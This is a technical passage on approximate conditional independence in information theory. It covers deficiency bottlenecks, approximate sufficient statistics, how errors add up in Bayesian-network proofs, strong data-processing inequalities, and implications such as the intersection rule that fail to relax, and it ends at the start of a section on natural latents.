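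*Bottleneck Problems* (2020) states the same idea as a constraint, maximising I(f(X);Y) over functions f with H(f(X)) ≤ R. If R is in bits, any f with at most 2^R values meets the constraint. According to Kolchinsky and colleagues, the entropy version has the same difficulty with β as the original when Y is a function of X.

### Replacing slack with deficiency

Banerjee and Montúfar (2018), in *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck*, replace the slack with the error

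Σ p(x) D(p(Y|x) || Σ p(t|x) v(Y|t)),

where the outer sum is over x and the inner one over t. For each x, this compares the true distribution of Y with the decoder's prediction, averaged over the possible values of T. Their deficiency is the smallest such error that any encoder p(t|x) can achieve with a given decoder v. By the convexity of KL divergence, it is at most I(X;Y|T) when v is the true p(y|t). It also equals the gap in expected logarithmic loss between the best predictions available through v and the best from X itself.

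Their displayed objective adds a weighted I(X;T) term to this deficiency. As written, it has a useless solution, because the deficiency can use one encoder while I(X;T) is computed from another. A perfect decoder then makes the deficiency zero and a constant encoder makes I(X;T) zero, so the total is zero. The version they train avoids this by using the same encoder in both terms.

Even then, a zero error doesn't mean that T is sufficient. In the noisy-bit example with a flip rate of 0.05, let the decoder predict Y = T with probability 0.944. Averaged over T, its prediction equals X with probability 0.95 × 0.944 + 0.05 × 0.056 = 0.9, just as the actual Y does. The error is zero, but the slack is 0.115 bits. T allows a perfect simulation of Y from X, but someone who has only one stored value of T predicts the actual Y less well than someone who has X.

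The averaging requires repeated draws of T for the same x, so the method suits a classifier that keeps its encoder and has access to the input. Banerjee and Montúfar used 12 draws per image when they tested their MNIST classifiers. When they also used 12 draws in training, accuracy was 98.78 per cent, compared with 98.69 per cent for the ordinary bottleneck at the same setting. They also report a reduction of about 50 bits in I(X;T). This is probably a reduction in the upper bound that they minimise, because the mutual information with one of 60,000 equally likely training images can't exceed 15.9 bits. On corrupted MNIST images, their methods made about 6 to 16 per cent fewer errors than the ordinary bottleneck. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, the difference was at most about 3 per cent, and the ordinary bottleneck sometimes made fewer errors.

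This deficiency averages KL divergence over x, so a small value doesn't limit the loss in every decision. Le Cam's deficiency is a worst case in total variation, as *Capturing and Interpreting Unique Information* (2023) notes. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) uses Le Cam's version for questions such as whether one data provider can replace another.

### How short a summary can be

Hayashi and Tan found that an approximate summary halves the memory needed for coin tosses, and the same holds with more parameters. If each of n observations takes one of k values, the distribution has d = k − 1 free parameters. The exact counts take about d log n bits, and an approximate summary takes about (d/2) log n. For a million rolls of a die, the counts take 93 bits and the approximate summary takes about 50, plus a constant that depends on the accuracy.

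For n coin tosses, their encoder divides the possible numbers of heads into blocks of neighbouring counts, with width proportional to √n, and records only which block contains the actual count. The decoder picks a count from that block at random and places that many heads at random among the tosses. With a million tosses and blocks of 250 counts, there are about 4,000 blocks, so recording the block takes 12 bits, compared with 20 for the exact count. For a fair coin, the rebuilt distribution is about 0.05 from the true one in total variation. Halving the block width halves this error and adds one bit.

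Under a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the exact number of heads in a million tosses has an entropy of 19.9 bits, but only 9.4 of those bits are information about the bias, according to a formula of Clarke and Barron.

The proofs assume a bounded set of parameters and some smoothness. Under variational distance, which Hayashi and Tan scale from 0 to 2, the rate (d/2) log n holds for every permitted average error below 2, including zero. Under KL divergence, they prove the same for exponential families, but for other families only when the permitted error is at least d/2 nats.

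The rate stays the same if the encoder sees the parameter instead of the data. With a leading coefficient below d/2, the KL error grows without limit, and the variational error can't stay below any fixed level less than 2. A simpler proof, using a continuity bound for mutual information, works only if the variational error goes to zero, because a fixed error could change the mutual information by an amount proportional to log n, which is as large as the quantity the proof has to bound.

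These lengths apply to a family of distributions chosen in advance. *Likelihood-Preserving Embeddings for Statistical Inference* (2025) uses neural networks as approximate sufficient statistics and makes a similar restriction. If the network's distortion of the likelihood goes to zero in probability as the data grow, likelihood-ratio tests, Bayes factors and maximum-likelihood estimates are the same in the limit as with the full data. But a summary that preserves the likelihood under every possible model has to be essentially invertible, because any two different data sets have different likelihood ratios under some pair of models and so can't share a summary.

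## Adding up errors along a chain of conditions

Most proofs use several approximate conditions, so the error in the conclusion depends on how their errors combine. The errors add if they are all conditional mutual informations or graph errors under one distribution P, but if each is a KL divergence from one approximation to the next, their sum can be far too small to bound the error in the conclusion.

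### Rules that follow from the chain rule

A few rules, known as the semi-graphoid axioms, give new conditional independences from old ones. One is symmetry, and the others are:

- **Decomposition:** if X is independent of the pair (Y, W) given Z, then X is independent of Y given Z.
- **Weak union:** under the same premise, X is independent of Y given W and Z.
- **Contraction:** if X is independent of Y given Z, and independent of W given Y and Z, then X is independent of the pair (Y, W) given Z.

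Kenig (2023), in *Approximate Implication for Probabilistic Graphical Models*, gives the approximate versions. They all come from expanding one quantity by the chain rule in two orders:

I(X;Y,W|Z) = I(X;Y|Z) + I(X;W|Y,Z) = I(X;W|Z) + I(X;Y|W,Z).

None of these terms can be negative. The first expansion therefore gives I(X;Y|Z) ≤ I(X;Y,W|Z), which is decomposition, and the second gives I(X;Y|W,Z) ≤ I(X;Y,W|Z), which is weak union. Neither rule adds any error. Contraction is the first expansion itself, so the error in its conclusion is exactly the sum of the errors in its premises. (In Kenig's list of the exact axioms, the second premise of contraction conditions on Y and W, a misprint for Y and Z.)

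Weak union adds no error, even though conditioning can create dependence, as it did for two coin tosses and their sum. Its premise bounds the information that one variable shares with a pair of others, here the other toss and the sum. One toss shares a full bit with that pair, so the half bit that the tosses share given the sum is within the bound.

Suppose A and B share 0.01 bits of information, and A and C share 0.02 bits given B. By contraction, A shares 0.03 bits with the pair (B, C), so by decomposition it shares at most 0.03 bits with C alone. The intersection rule, which often accompanies these axioms, has no bound of this kind.

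### Combining graphs

The error of a Bayesian network is the sum of I(X_i; earlier variables | parents of X_i) over all variables X_i. Wentworth and Lorell use this sum to derive rules for whole graphs.

The first rule, called the Frankenstein rule, combines two graphs over the same variables. If some ordering of the variables puts parents before children in both graphs, we can build a new graph by taking the arrows into each variable from either one. The new graph's error is at most the sum of the two original graphs' errors. To prove this, we compute the error terms of all three graphs in the shared ordering. The term for X_i then depends only on the parents of X_i, so the new graph has the same term for X_i as the graph that supplied its arrows. The new graph's error is therefore the sum of the chosen terms, which can't exceed the sum of both graphs' errors because the terms left out can't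 be negative.

The proof gives a tighter bound than the rule because it includes only the chosen terms. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier post, *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets*, states both bounds. The tighter one matters most when a proof combines many graphs.

The shared ordering is essential. Let X and Y be copies of one fair bit. The graphs X → Y and Y → X both have zero error. Taking the arrows into X from the first and the arrows into Y from the second gives a graph with no arrows, which has an error of one bit.

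If one of the graphs lacks a variable, we can add the variable with arrows into it from all the others. This adds no error, because P(new variable | all others) is exact, but it puts the new variable last in the ordering.

The rule can turn separate statements about each variable into a bound on the error of joint independence. If each X_i shares at most ε_i bits with all the others together, the error of the graph with no arrows is Σ I(X_i; earlier variables), which is at most Σ ε_i. The first variable contributes nothing, so placing the variable with the largest ε_i first removes that term from the bound. For 100 variables that each share at most 0.001 bits with the rest, the bound is 0.099 bits. The bound is attained by n copies of a single fair bit, which have an error of n − 1 bits.

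### Transferring and weakening a factorisation

If a distribution Q satisfies a graph exactly and D(P||Q) ≤ ε, then P satisfies the graph with error at most ε. This follows from the earlier theorem that the graph error is at most D(P||Q).

A third rule is that if every distribution that satisfies graph G also satisfies graph H, then the error of H is at most the error of G. To prove this, let Q be the product of P(x_i|parents of x_i in G), so that D(P||Q) is the error of G. Since Q satisfies G, it also satisfies H, and the transfer rule then bounds the error of H by D(P||Q).

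Adding an arrow therefore doesn't increase the error as long as it creates no cycle, but reversing one often does. The original post also allowed any reordering within a group of variables in which every pair is joined by an arrow, but a later edit withdrew this. For example, let A, B and C be copies of one fair bit. The graph A → B → C has zero error, but reversing the arrow between B and C gives A → B ← C, whose error is I(A;C), or one bit. Reordering a group doesn't increase the error if no arrows enter the group from outside.

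The same argument covers any conditional independence that can be read off a graph. The standard test is d-separation. A set C d-separates A from B if it blocks every path between them, ignoring the direction of the arrows. A path is blocked if it passes through a member of C where the arrows don't meet head to head. It is also blocked if two arrows meet head to head at a variable, and neither that variable nor any of its descendants is in C. If C d-separates A from B, then

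I(A;B|C) ≤ graph error.

To see this, take the product distribution Q again. Under Q, A and B are exactly independent given C. Ignoring the other variables can't increase the KL divergence, so the divergence between the distributions of (A, B, C) under P and Q is at most the graph error. The theorem about the nearest conditionally independent distribution implies that I(A;B|C) is at most this divergence, and therefore at most the graph error. *Approximate Implication with d-Separation* (2021) announced this result. Kenig gives a simpler proof that uses only the basic inequalities of entropy, and describes a family of cases in which equality holds.

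### Attaching a nearly determined variable

Suppose a graph over X and other variables Z has error ε′, and H(Y|X) ≤ ε. Adding Y as a child of X gives a graph with error at most ε + ε′. By the chain rule, the new error is

ε′ + I(Y;Z|X) ≤ ε′ + H(Y|X).

Wentworth and Lorell call this the dangly bit lemma. Its bound can be very loose. If Y is a copy of the bit X, flipped with probability 0.1 by independent noise, then H(Y|X) is 0.469 bits but I(Y;Z|X) is zero, so attaching Y adds no error. The lemma is useful when Y is almost a function of X and nobody knows how Y relates to Z. The bound holds even if Z contains a copy of Y, in which case the added error is the full H(Y|X).

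The coin median example combines these rules. Two batches of 1,000 tosses are exactly independent given the coin's bias, so the graph batch 1 ← bias → batch 2 has zero error. The median of the first batch has a conditional entropy of 0.058 bits given the second batch, so attaching this median to batch 2 gives a graph with an error of 0.058 bits. In this graph, the bias d-separates the median from batch 1, so I(median; batch 1 | bias) is at most 0.058 bits. Since batch 1 determines its median, this quantity equals H(median | bias), which means the bias determines the median to within 0.058 bits.

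Wentworth and Lorell devised these rules for a theorem on approximate natural latents. Here that theorem gives an upper bound of 0.12 bits, while the true value is about 0.041 bits. The theorem counts the error of 0.058 for both batches, although the first batch determines the median exactly. Tracking the errors separately gives a better bound, which Wentworth and Lorell leave as an exercise.

### KL divergence has no triangle inequality

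Every sum so far has used averages under the same P. A chain of approximations, in which Q approximates P and R approximates Q, mixes averages under P with averages under Q. Let P, Q and R be coins with heads probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.001. In nats, D(P||Q) is 0.511 and D(Q||R) is 0.367, which add up to 0.878, but D(P||R) is 2.76.

The exact relation is

D(P||R) = D(P||Q) + Σ P(x) ln (Q(x)/R(x)).

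The last sum averages log(Q/R) under P, while D(Q||R) averages it under Q. Heads is a hundred times as likely under Q as under R, but it has probability only 0.1 under Q, so this large ratio adds little to D(Q||R). Under P, heads has probability 0.5, so the second step contributes 2.25 nats.

Multiplying the sum by a constant doesn't make the inequality hold in general. For three coins with heads probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and e^(−100), the divergences are 1.61 nats from the first to the second and 0.94 from the second to the third, but 49 from the first to the third.

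The transfer rule requires Q to satisfy the graph exactly because two small errors can otherwise combine into a much larger one. Suppose X and Z are always equal. Under Q, they are 0 with probability 0.999, and otherwise equally likely to take any of 2^20 other values. Their mutual information is 0.031 bits, so Q nearly satisfies the graph with no arrows. Now suppose P raises the total probability of the other values from 0.001 to 0.01. D(P||Q) is only 0.020 bits, but the mutual information under P is 0.281 bits, over five times the sum of D(P||Q) and the mutual information under Q.

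### Adding first or converting first

Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each with a KL error of 0.0001 nats, and the final bound must be in total variation. Adding the KL errors gives 0.01 nats, which Pinsker's inequality converts to √(0.01/2) = 0.071. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each step instead gives 0.0071 per step, which adds up to 0.71. For n equal steps, converting before adding makes the bound √n times larger.

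Errors can be added before converting to total variation if each is an average under the true distribution P, as the terms of a graph error are. For example, suppose 100 tosses of a coin with heads probability 0.507 are modelled as tosses of a fair coin. Each toss contributes about 0.0001 nats, and the chain rule adds these to 0.01. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance between the two distributions of the whole record by 0.071, which is close to the actual distance of about 0.056.

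The divergences cannot be added first if 0.0001 nats is the divergence of each distribution in a sequence from the next, because KL divergence, unlike total variation, has no triangle inequality. The total variation bound of 0.71 still holds and can be nearly exact. For example, a coin's heads probability can move from 0.175 to 0.825 in 100 such steps, so the first and last coins are 0.65 apart in total variation. The KL divergence between them is about 1 nat, a hundred times the sum of the steps' divergences.

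A sequence of approximations can still use KL divergence if each step is assessed under P. Boyen and Koller (2013), in *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, a paper that dates from 1998, define the error of replacing Q by a simpler distribution R as

D(P||R) − D(P||Q).

These errors add by definition, but they depend on P, which is usually unknown. Boyen and Koller point out that it is enough for ln (Q(x)/R(x)) to be at most ε for every x, because its average under any P is then at most ε. In the three-coin example, this gives an upper bound of ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats for the second step, well above its actual error of 2.25 nats.

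### When errors shrink along the way

A noisy step brings distributions closer together, which reduces errors from earlier steps. For a kernel K, the contraction coefficient in total variation, η_TV, is the largest ratio of TV(KP,KQ) to TV(P,Q). The coefficient for KL divergence, η_KL, is the largest ratio of D(KP||KQ) to D(P||Q). A data-processing inequality with a factor below 1 is called a strong data-processing inequality.

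Dobrushin showed that η_TV is the largest total variation distance between the outputs of K for two fixed inputs. To prove this, let t = TV(P,Q), and let Δ and Δ′ be the excess of P over Q and of Q over P, each scaled to sum to 1. Then P − Q = t(Δ − Δ′), so TV(KP,KQ) = t TV(KΔ,KΔ′). Both KΔ and KΔ′ are mixtures of outputs for fixed inputs, so the distance between them is at most the largest distance between two of those outputs.

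Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, review what is known about these coefficients. η_KL is never larger than η_TV. It also limits how much information survives: if U → X → Y is a Markov chain and K turns X into Y, then

I(U;Y) ≤ η_KL I(U;X).

For a channel that flips a bit with probability q, η_TV is |1 − 2q| and η_KL is (1 − 2q)². At q = 0.1 these are 0.8 and 0.64. The table shows what happens to a fair bit passing through several such channels in a row.

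| Channels | Information about the original bit | Bound from η_KL | Total variation between the outputs for 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 bits | 0.640 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.320 bits | 0.410 | 0.640 |
| 5 | 0.079 bits | 0.107 | 0.328 |
| 10 | 0.0083 bits | 0.0115 | 0.107 |

Now suppose each step also introduces a new error of ε, in Boyen and Koller's sense. The old error is multiplied by at most η = η_KL, so the total is at most

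ε + ηε + η²ε + … = ε/(1 − η).

With ε = 0.0001 nats and η = 0.64, the error never exceeds 0.00028 nats for any number of steps. The corresponding bound in total variation is 0.012, compared with 0.071 for 100 steps without contraction. Converting each step's error to total variation before adding gives a bound of 0.0071/(1 − 0.8) = 0.035.

Boyen and Koller used this argument for systems whose state is hidden, such as the traffic on a freeway. A program keeps a probability distribution over the state, updates it as time passes and observations arrive, and replaces it with a simpler one at each step to limit computation. Advancing the distribution by one time step multiplies the KL error by at most 1 − γ, where γ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions for any two starting states. This is the bound η_KL ≤ η_TV again, because γ = 1 − η_TV. By the chain rule, an observation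 doesn't increase the error on average, though a surprising one can. If each simplification adds at most ε to the error, the expected error therefore stays below ε/γ.

They define D in nats, but their formula for converting the result to a sum of absolute differences, √(2 ln 2 · D), requires D in bits. The correct formula for nats is √(2D), so theirs gives values about 17 per cent too small. They also believed that their contraction result was new, but Polyanskiy and Wu trace such inequalities to work by Ahlswede and Gács in 1976.

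Contraction isn't guaranteed. Suppose a channel has four letters in a circle and sends each letter either unchanged or as the next one, with equal probability. The first and third letters never produce the same output, so both coefficients are 1. If the four letters are equally likely, the channel still removes at least a fixed fraction of any information about them, by Polyanskiy and Wu's criterion. Normal noise added to a signal of limited average power also has a coefficient of 1, and the information still decreases, but not by a fixed fraction.

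Contraction is also weaker when there are several routes from the source to the output. Polyanskiy and Wu bound the contraction coefficient for Bayesian networks by independently keeping each variable with probability equal to its η_KL and deleting it otherwise. The coefficient from a source to a set of variables is at most the probability that a path of kept variables connects them. For two noisy readings of the same bit, each with η_KL = 0.64, this probability is 1 − 0.36² = 0.870. If the bit is fair, the two readings together carry 0.742 bits of information about it, which is within the bound.

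In large systems the guarantee can become useless. A single bit that flips with probability 0.1 per step has γ = 0.2. For 20 such bits flipping independently, the worst pair of starting states is all zeros and all ones, and the overlap of their outputs is only about 0.000008, so the bound on the accumulated error rises from 5ε to more than 100,000ε.

Boyen and Koller proved that the rate for single bits applies again if the approximate distribution treats the bits as independent, even if they are dependent in the true distribution. The guarantee is weaker if the parts of the system interact. Suppose each part depends on at most r parts and influences at most q, counting itself both times. Then γ falls to (γ/r)^q. With γ = 0.2 and r = q = 2, the new rate is 0.01, so the bound on the accumulated error is 100ε.

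## Implications that hold exactly but fail approximately

Contraction and the other rules of the previous section carry over to approximate conditions at no extra cost. Each has a relaxation, an inequality of the form

slack in the conclusion ≤ λ × (sum of the slacks in the premises),

with λ = 1. The factor λ has to be the same for every distribution. Some valid implications between conditional independences have no finite λ, and for these a correct proof of the exact statement doesn't give a bound of this form.

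### The intersection rule

If X is independent of Y given W, and independent of W given Y, then X is independent of the pair (Y, W). This intersection rule holds for strictly positive distributions, in which every combination of values has positive probability. The proof starts from the premises, which give P(X|y) = P(X|y,w) = P(X|w) for any values y and w. Since every y can occur with every w, all these conditional distributions are the same, so the distribution of X doesn't depend on the values of Y and W.

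Now let X be a fair bit, and let Y and W be two copies of it, each flipped independently with probability 0.001. All eight combinations have positive probability. I(X;Y|W) and I(X;W|Y) are both only 0.0094 bits, because either copy alone leaves just 0.0114 bits of uncertainty about X. Yet Y alone provides more than 0.988 bits of information about X, and Y and W together provide 0.998. With a flip probability of one in a million, the conclusion fails by over 25,000 times the sum of the two conditional mutual informations.

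The exact proof compares P(X|y) with P(X|w) at pairs where y and w differ. The premises fail badly at those pairs, by about 4 bits, but the pairs occur in only two of every thousand cases, so they barely affect the average error.

Kenig proved that no finite factor works, even for strictly positive distributions. The proof uses three bits that are nearly always equal, plus some unnecessary variables.

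This matters for Markov networks, which are undirected graphs of conditional independence. A program that learns such a network from data typically leaves out the edge between two variables if they are nearly independent given all the rest. Users then infer further independences from the graph by treating two groups of variables as independent given any set whose removal disconnects them, which relies on intersection. In the example, a program with a threshold of 0.01 bits would leave out all three edges and so present X, Y and W as independent. Directed graphs don't have this problem, because d-separation relaxes with a factor of 1.

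There are two ways to repair the rule. One is to add a term for the information that Y and W share:

I(X;Y,W) ≤ I(X;Y|W) + I(X;W|Y) + I(Y;W).

This follows from the chain rule and holds for every distribution. In the example it is an equality, with I(Y;W) = 0.979 bits. In *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, Doubrovinski (2026) finds that a similar result for computable functions of two arguments also needs the mutual information of the arguments.

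The other repair replaces positivity with a numerical lower bound. Suppose that P(y,w) ≥ c P(y) P(w) for all y and w, with c > 0, and that each premise has a slack of at most ε nats. By Pinsker's inequality, P(X|y,w) is on average within √(ε/2) of both P(X|y) and P(X|w), so those two are on average within √(2ε) of each other. Drawing y and w independently instead increases this bound by a factor of at most 1/c, to √(2ε)/c. Averaging over w then gives the same bound on the average distance between P(X|y) and P(X). With c = 1/2 and ε = 0.0001, the bound is about 0.028. In the example, c is only 0.004, so the bound exceeds 1.

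### Common functions and the double Markov property

*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) notes that the exact rule needs less than strict positivity. The proof uses a graph with a vertex for each value of Y and each value of W, and an edge between y and w if they can occur together. P(X|y) is the same for every y in a connected component, so the rule holds if the graph is connected. *On the Intersection Property of Conditional Independence* (2014) gives conditions for variables with densities.

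Suppose I(X;Y|W) = I(X;W|Y) = 0. The graph may have several components, so let V be the one that contains the values of Y and W. Then V is a function of Y and also a function of W, and X is independent of (Y, W) given V, so I(X;Y,W|V) = 0. This is the double Markov property. It holds whenever X, Y and W take finitely many values, and the intersection rule is the special case in which V is constant.

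The entropy of V is the Gács–Körner common information of Y and W, which is the largest entropy of any variable that Y and W each determine. If Y is a fair bit and W is an exact copy, the graph has two components and the common information is one bit. If the copy has any noise, every pair of values can occur, so the graph is connected and the common information is zero. At a flip probability of one in a million, the mutual information is still 0.99998 bits.

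A Markov chain also shows the jump. *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) computes the common information by redrawing the two variables in turn, each from its distribution given the other. Only the component never changes. With noise of 0.001, the bit lasts about a thousand redraws on average before it flips.

Longer sequences don't help. Gács and Körner showed that two people who each see one side of a long series of noisy pairs can't extract matching random bits at any positive rate, even if the probability of a mismatch only has to approach zero rather than equal it. *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem* (2023) gives a simpler argument, and *Common information revisited* (Razenshteyn, 2011) proves a quantitative version.

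Wyner's common information has no such jump. It is the least information a variable can carry about the pair while making the two conditionally independent. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) contrasts its uniform continuity with the discontinuity of the Gács–Körner quantity. For a fair bit and a copy flipped with probability 0.001, Wyner's common information is between 0.988 bits and one bit. Salamatian, Cohen and Médard (2016), in *Maximum Entropy Functions*, instead relax the Gács–Körner condition for data compression, where extra information from a helper lets the two sources send less. The jump in the Gács–Körner quantity also explains why a small mixture can destroy an exact deterministic natural latent, which the next section covers.

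In the double Markov property, it seems reasonable to let V be only approximately a function of Y and of W. For the two noisy copies this works. Taking V = Y gives H(V|W) = 0.021 bits and I(X;Y,W|V) = 0.0094 bits. But no constant factor works in general, which follows from a result of Kaced and Romashchenko (2012), in *Conditional Information Inequalities for Entropic and Almost Entropic Points*. For any variables B and V, the chain rule gives

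I(Y;W) ≤ I(Y;W|X) + I(Y;W|B) + I(X;B) + 2H(V|Y) + 2H(V|W) + I(X;Y,W|V).

Without the three terms that contain V, this is Ingleton's inequality, which holds for some distributions and fails for others. Kaced and Romashchenko constructed binary variables for which I(X;Y|W) and I(X;W|Y) are of order ε³, but Ingleton's inequality fails by about 2.9ε² bits. For any choice of V, the terms that contain it must make up that difference. So if the premises have error s, the conclusion can have error of order s^(2/3), which exceeds any fixed multiple of s when s is small enough.

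### Which implications relax

Kenig and Suciu (2018), in *Integrity Constraints Revisited*, asked which exact implications have a relaxation. They were motivated by databases, where a constraint such as "the postcode determines the city" often holds for most records but not all. Such a constraint is called a functional dependency, and its slack is a conditional entropy. If a key is meant to identify each record but the conditional entropy of the record given the key is 0.01 bits, the table has at most 0.7 per cent more records than distinct keys.

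The table lists the factors they found and Kenig's later improvements, for n variables. A conditional independence is saturated if it involves all n variables, and marginal if it conditions on nothing.

| Premises | Conclusion | Factor λ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| the independences that define a Bayesian network | any that d-separation gives | 1 | Kenig |
| saturated independences and functional dependencies | a functional dependency | 1 | Kenig and Suciu |
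| the same | I(A;B\|C) = 0 | number of variables in A or in B, whichever is smaller | Kenig |
| marginal independences | I(A;B\|C) = 0 | the same | Kenig |
| any, if Shannon inequalities prove the implication | any | finite, at most (2^n)! | Kenig and Suciu |
| any, if the implication holds for every distribution | any | sometimes none | Kenig and Suciu |

For the third row, Kenig and Suciu's earlier factor was n²/4. With 20 variables, Kenig's result reduces the worst-case factor from 100 to 10. The missing edges of a Markov network are also saturated independences, but this row doesn't apply to them because the conclusions drawn from the network's separators generally follow only for positive distributions.

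The fifth row covers most proofs in practice. The basic Shannon inequalities are that entropies, conditional entropies and conditional mutual informations are never negative, and the other Shannon inequalities follow by adding these up. There are finitely many basic ones for a given n, so linear programming applies. If the implication holds for every assignment of entropies that satisfies these inequalities, the conclusion is at most a fixed weighted sum of the premises, and the weights give λ.

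The weights record how often a proof uses each premise. For example, suppose A and B each determine Z. Suppose also that A and B are independent given C and also given D, that C and D are independent given E, and that A and E are independent. Then Z is constant. The proof uses one inequality four times, namely that H(Z) ≤ I(A;B) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|B), with or without further conditioning:

- H(Z|C) ≤ I(A;B|C) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|B)
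- H(Z|D) ≤ I(A;B|D) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|B)
- H(Z|E) ≤ I(C;D|E) + H(Z|C) + H(Z|D)
- H(Z) ≤ I(A;E) + H(Z|A) + H(Z|E)

Substituting each line into the next gives a bound on H(Z) in which H(Z|A) has weight 3, H(Z|B) has weight 2 and every other term has weight 1. Dougherty, Freiling and Zeger found this inequality, and neither the 3 nor the 2 can be smaller. Before they came across it, Kenig and Suciu had conjectured that a factor of 1 was always enough. Their upper limit on the factor is (2^n)!, which is about 21 trillion for four variables, and they doubt that this limit is tight.

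### Failure without any positivity condition

The intersection rule fails for some distributions with zero probabilities, so one might blame its lack of a relaxation on that. Kenig and Suciu showed that an implication can hold for every distribution and still not relax. The implication is that if

I(C;D|A) = I(C;D|B) = I(A;B) = I(B;C|D) = 0,

then I(C;D) = 0. Their counterexample, which they took from Kaced and Romashchenko, has four bits. In the order A, B, C, D, the values 0000 and 0101 have probability 1/2 − ε each, and 1010 and 1100 have probability ε each. The first three premises then hold exactly. The fourth has a slack of about 2.9ε² bits, while I(C;D) is about ε bits.

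| ε | Sum of the slacks in the premises | I(C;D) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00029 bits | 0.0098 bits | 34 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000029 bits | 0.0010 bits | about 350 |

Here the error in the conclusion still goes to zero, at the rate of the square root of the slack. Another construction by Kaced and Romashchenko leads to a much worse failure. It concerns an inequality that Zhang and Yeung proved in 1997: if I(A;B) = I(A;B|C) = 0, then I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + I(C;D|B). So if I(C;D|A) and I(C;D|B) are also zero, I(C;D) is zero too.

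This counterexample uses arithmetic modulo a prime q, so each coordinate has q possible values. C is a random non-vertical line, A and B are random points drawn independently from C, and D is a random parabola that meets C at exactly those points (or touches it, if A and B coincide). A and B are therefore independent given C, and C and D are independent given either point. The only premise that fails is that A and B are independent without conditioning on C, because they coincide slightly more often than independent points would, and I(A;B) is (log q)/q bits. But C and D always meet, whereas about half of all lines miss a given parabola, so I(C;D) is 1 − 1/q bits. With q = 10,007, the premises fail by a total of 0.0013 bits, and the conclusion that C and D are independent fails by 0.9999 bits.

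### The guarantee that survives

If the number of values of each variable is fixed and the exact implication holds for every distribution, the error in the conclusion must go to zero with the slack. Otherwise there would be a sequence of distributions whose slack goes to zero while the error stays above some fixed level. Some subsequence would converge, and because conditional mutual information is continuous for finite alphabets, its limit would violate the exact implication. This argument doesn't apply to the parabola example because the number of values grows with q. At q = 10,007, each point has about 100 million possible values. Nor does it apply to the intersection rule, because the limit of the noisy copies isn't strictly positive.

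This argument gives no rate. Kenig and Suciu proved a bound that doesn't mention the number of values. For every η > 0 there is a λ such that

slack in the conclusion ≤ λ × (sum of the slacks in the premises) + η × (joint entropy of all the variables).

Reducing η generally makes λ larger. A simple example shows why this trade-off helps. Suppose x, y and z are non-negative numbers with x² ≤ yz. Then y = 0 implies x = 0, but there is no fixed λ for which x ≤ λy always holds, because z can be large. However, x ≤ λy + z/(4λ) holds for every positive λ.

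For the four-bit implication, an inequality of Matúš makes the trade-off explicit. For every whole number k ≥ 1,

I(C;D) ≤ I(C;D|A) + ((k + 3)/2) I(C;D|B) + I(A;B) + ((k + 1)/2) I(B;C|D) + (1/k) I(B;D|C).

The last term isn't a premise, but a large k makes it small. In the example with ε = 0.01, I(B;D|C) is 0.92 bits, and k = 80 gives an upper bound of 0.023 bits, compared with the true value of 0.0098 bits. (Kenig and Suciu print (k − 1)/2 as the coefficient of I(B;C|D). That version is false at k = 1, as swapping C and D in the example shows.) If I(B;D|C) is bounded, choosing the best k for each slack s gives a bound of order √s.

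In general, the theorem doesn't give λ for a chosen η, so getting a number from it requires a further inequality like this one. The theorem also requires the exact implication to hold both for entropies of actual distributions and for limits of those entropies. Kaced and Romashchenko proved that Zhang and Yeung's inequality fails for some such limits, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Testing whether a proof relaxes

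An exact implication still holds approximately if every step of its proof uses only a chain rule or the fact that some information quantity isn't negative. Keeping the terms that the exact proof sets to zero, as in the four lines about Z, then bounds the error in the conclusion by a constant factor times the total error in the assumptions. That factor may be larger than necessary. A linear programme finds the smallest factor that Shannon inequalities can prove, and for four variables it has only 15 unknown entropies and 28 basic inequalities.

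If a step in a proof divides by a probability or requires every pair of values to be possible, the proof needs a lower limit on the probabilities, and that limit will appear in the error bound.

A step that relies on an event being impossible is harder to spot. Kaced and Romashchenko prove one of their inequalities under the assumptions that A and B determine C and that A and B are independent given C. They replace the distribution of A, B, C and D with one that keeps the distributions of (A, C, D) and (B, C, D) but makes A and B independent given C and D. Because A and B were independent given C, any values of A and B that occur together in the new distribution could already occur together in the old one, so they still determine C. If the assumptions hold only approximately, a pair that was rare in the old distribution may be common in the new one, so a small H(C|A,B) in the old distribution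 doesn't guarantee a small one in the new. They proved that this inequality has no relaxation. The construction of V in the double Markov property also depends on which pairs are possible, and they point out that it is the only step in one of their proofs that Shannon inequalities can't replace.

Conditional independence can also disappear in a limit. *Coupling Markov chains with a common image chain* (2026) gives a simple example. Let E be an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses, and let U_n be the n-th toss together with the whole of E. Given E, U_n is fixed, so it is independent of a copy of itself. As n grows, the joint distribution of U_n and its copy converges to that of (B, E) and a copy of (B, E), where B is a new fair toss independent of E. Given E, the two limiting variables share the random bit B, so they are not conditionally independent. This can't happen when the variables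 have a fixed finite number of values, so a proof that takes a limit should state how many values its variables can have.

Failing the test doesn't rule out a relaxation, because a different proof might use only Shannon inequalities. An unbounded linear programme doesn't rule one out either, because the relaxation might depend on an inequality that doesn't follow from Shannon inequalities. Zhang and Yeung found such an inequality in 1998. It holds for every distribution, with fixed constants, and is the case k = 1 of the inequality of Matúš above. Showing that an implication has no relaxation requires a family of distributions for which the ratio of conclusion to premises grows without limit. The examples here suggest looking for one by making the events that the exact proof excludes possible but rare, then comparing how fast the conclusion and the premises shrink.

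## Natural latents with approximate conditions

A natural latent is a latent variable that captures what two observed variables have in common and nothing else. *A visual guide to natural latents* gives the example of a field of sunflowers, which are tall and yellow, and tulips, which are short and red. Height and colour are strongly related across the field, but unrelated among plants of the same species. The species therefore accounts for the whole relationship, and can be identified from either height or colour alone.

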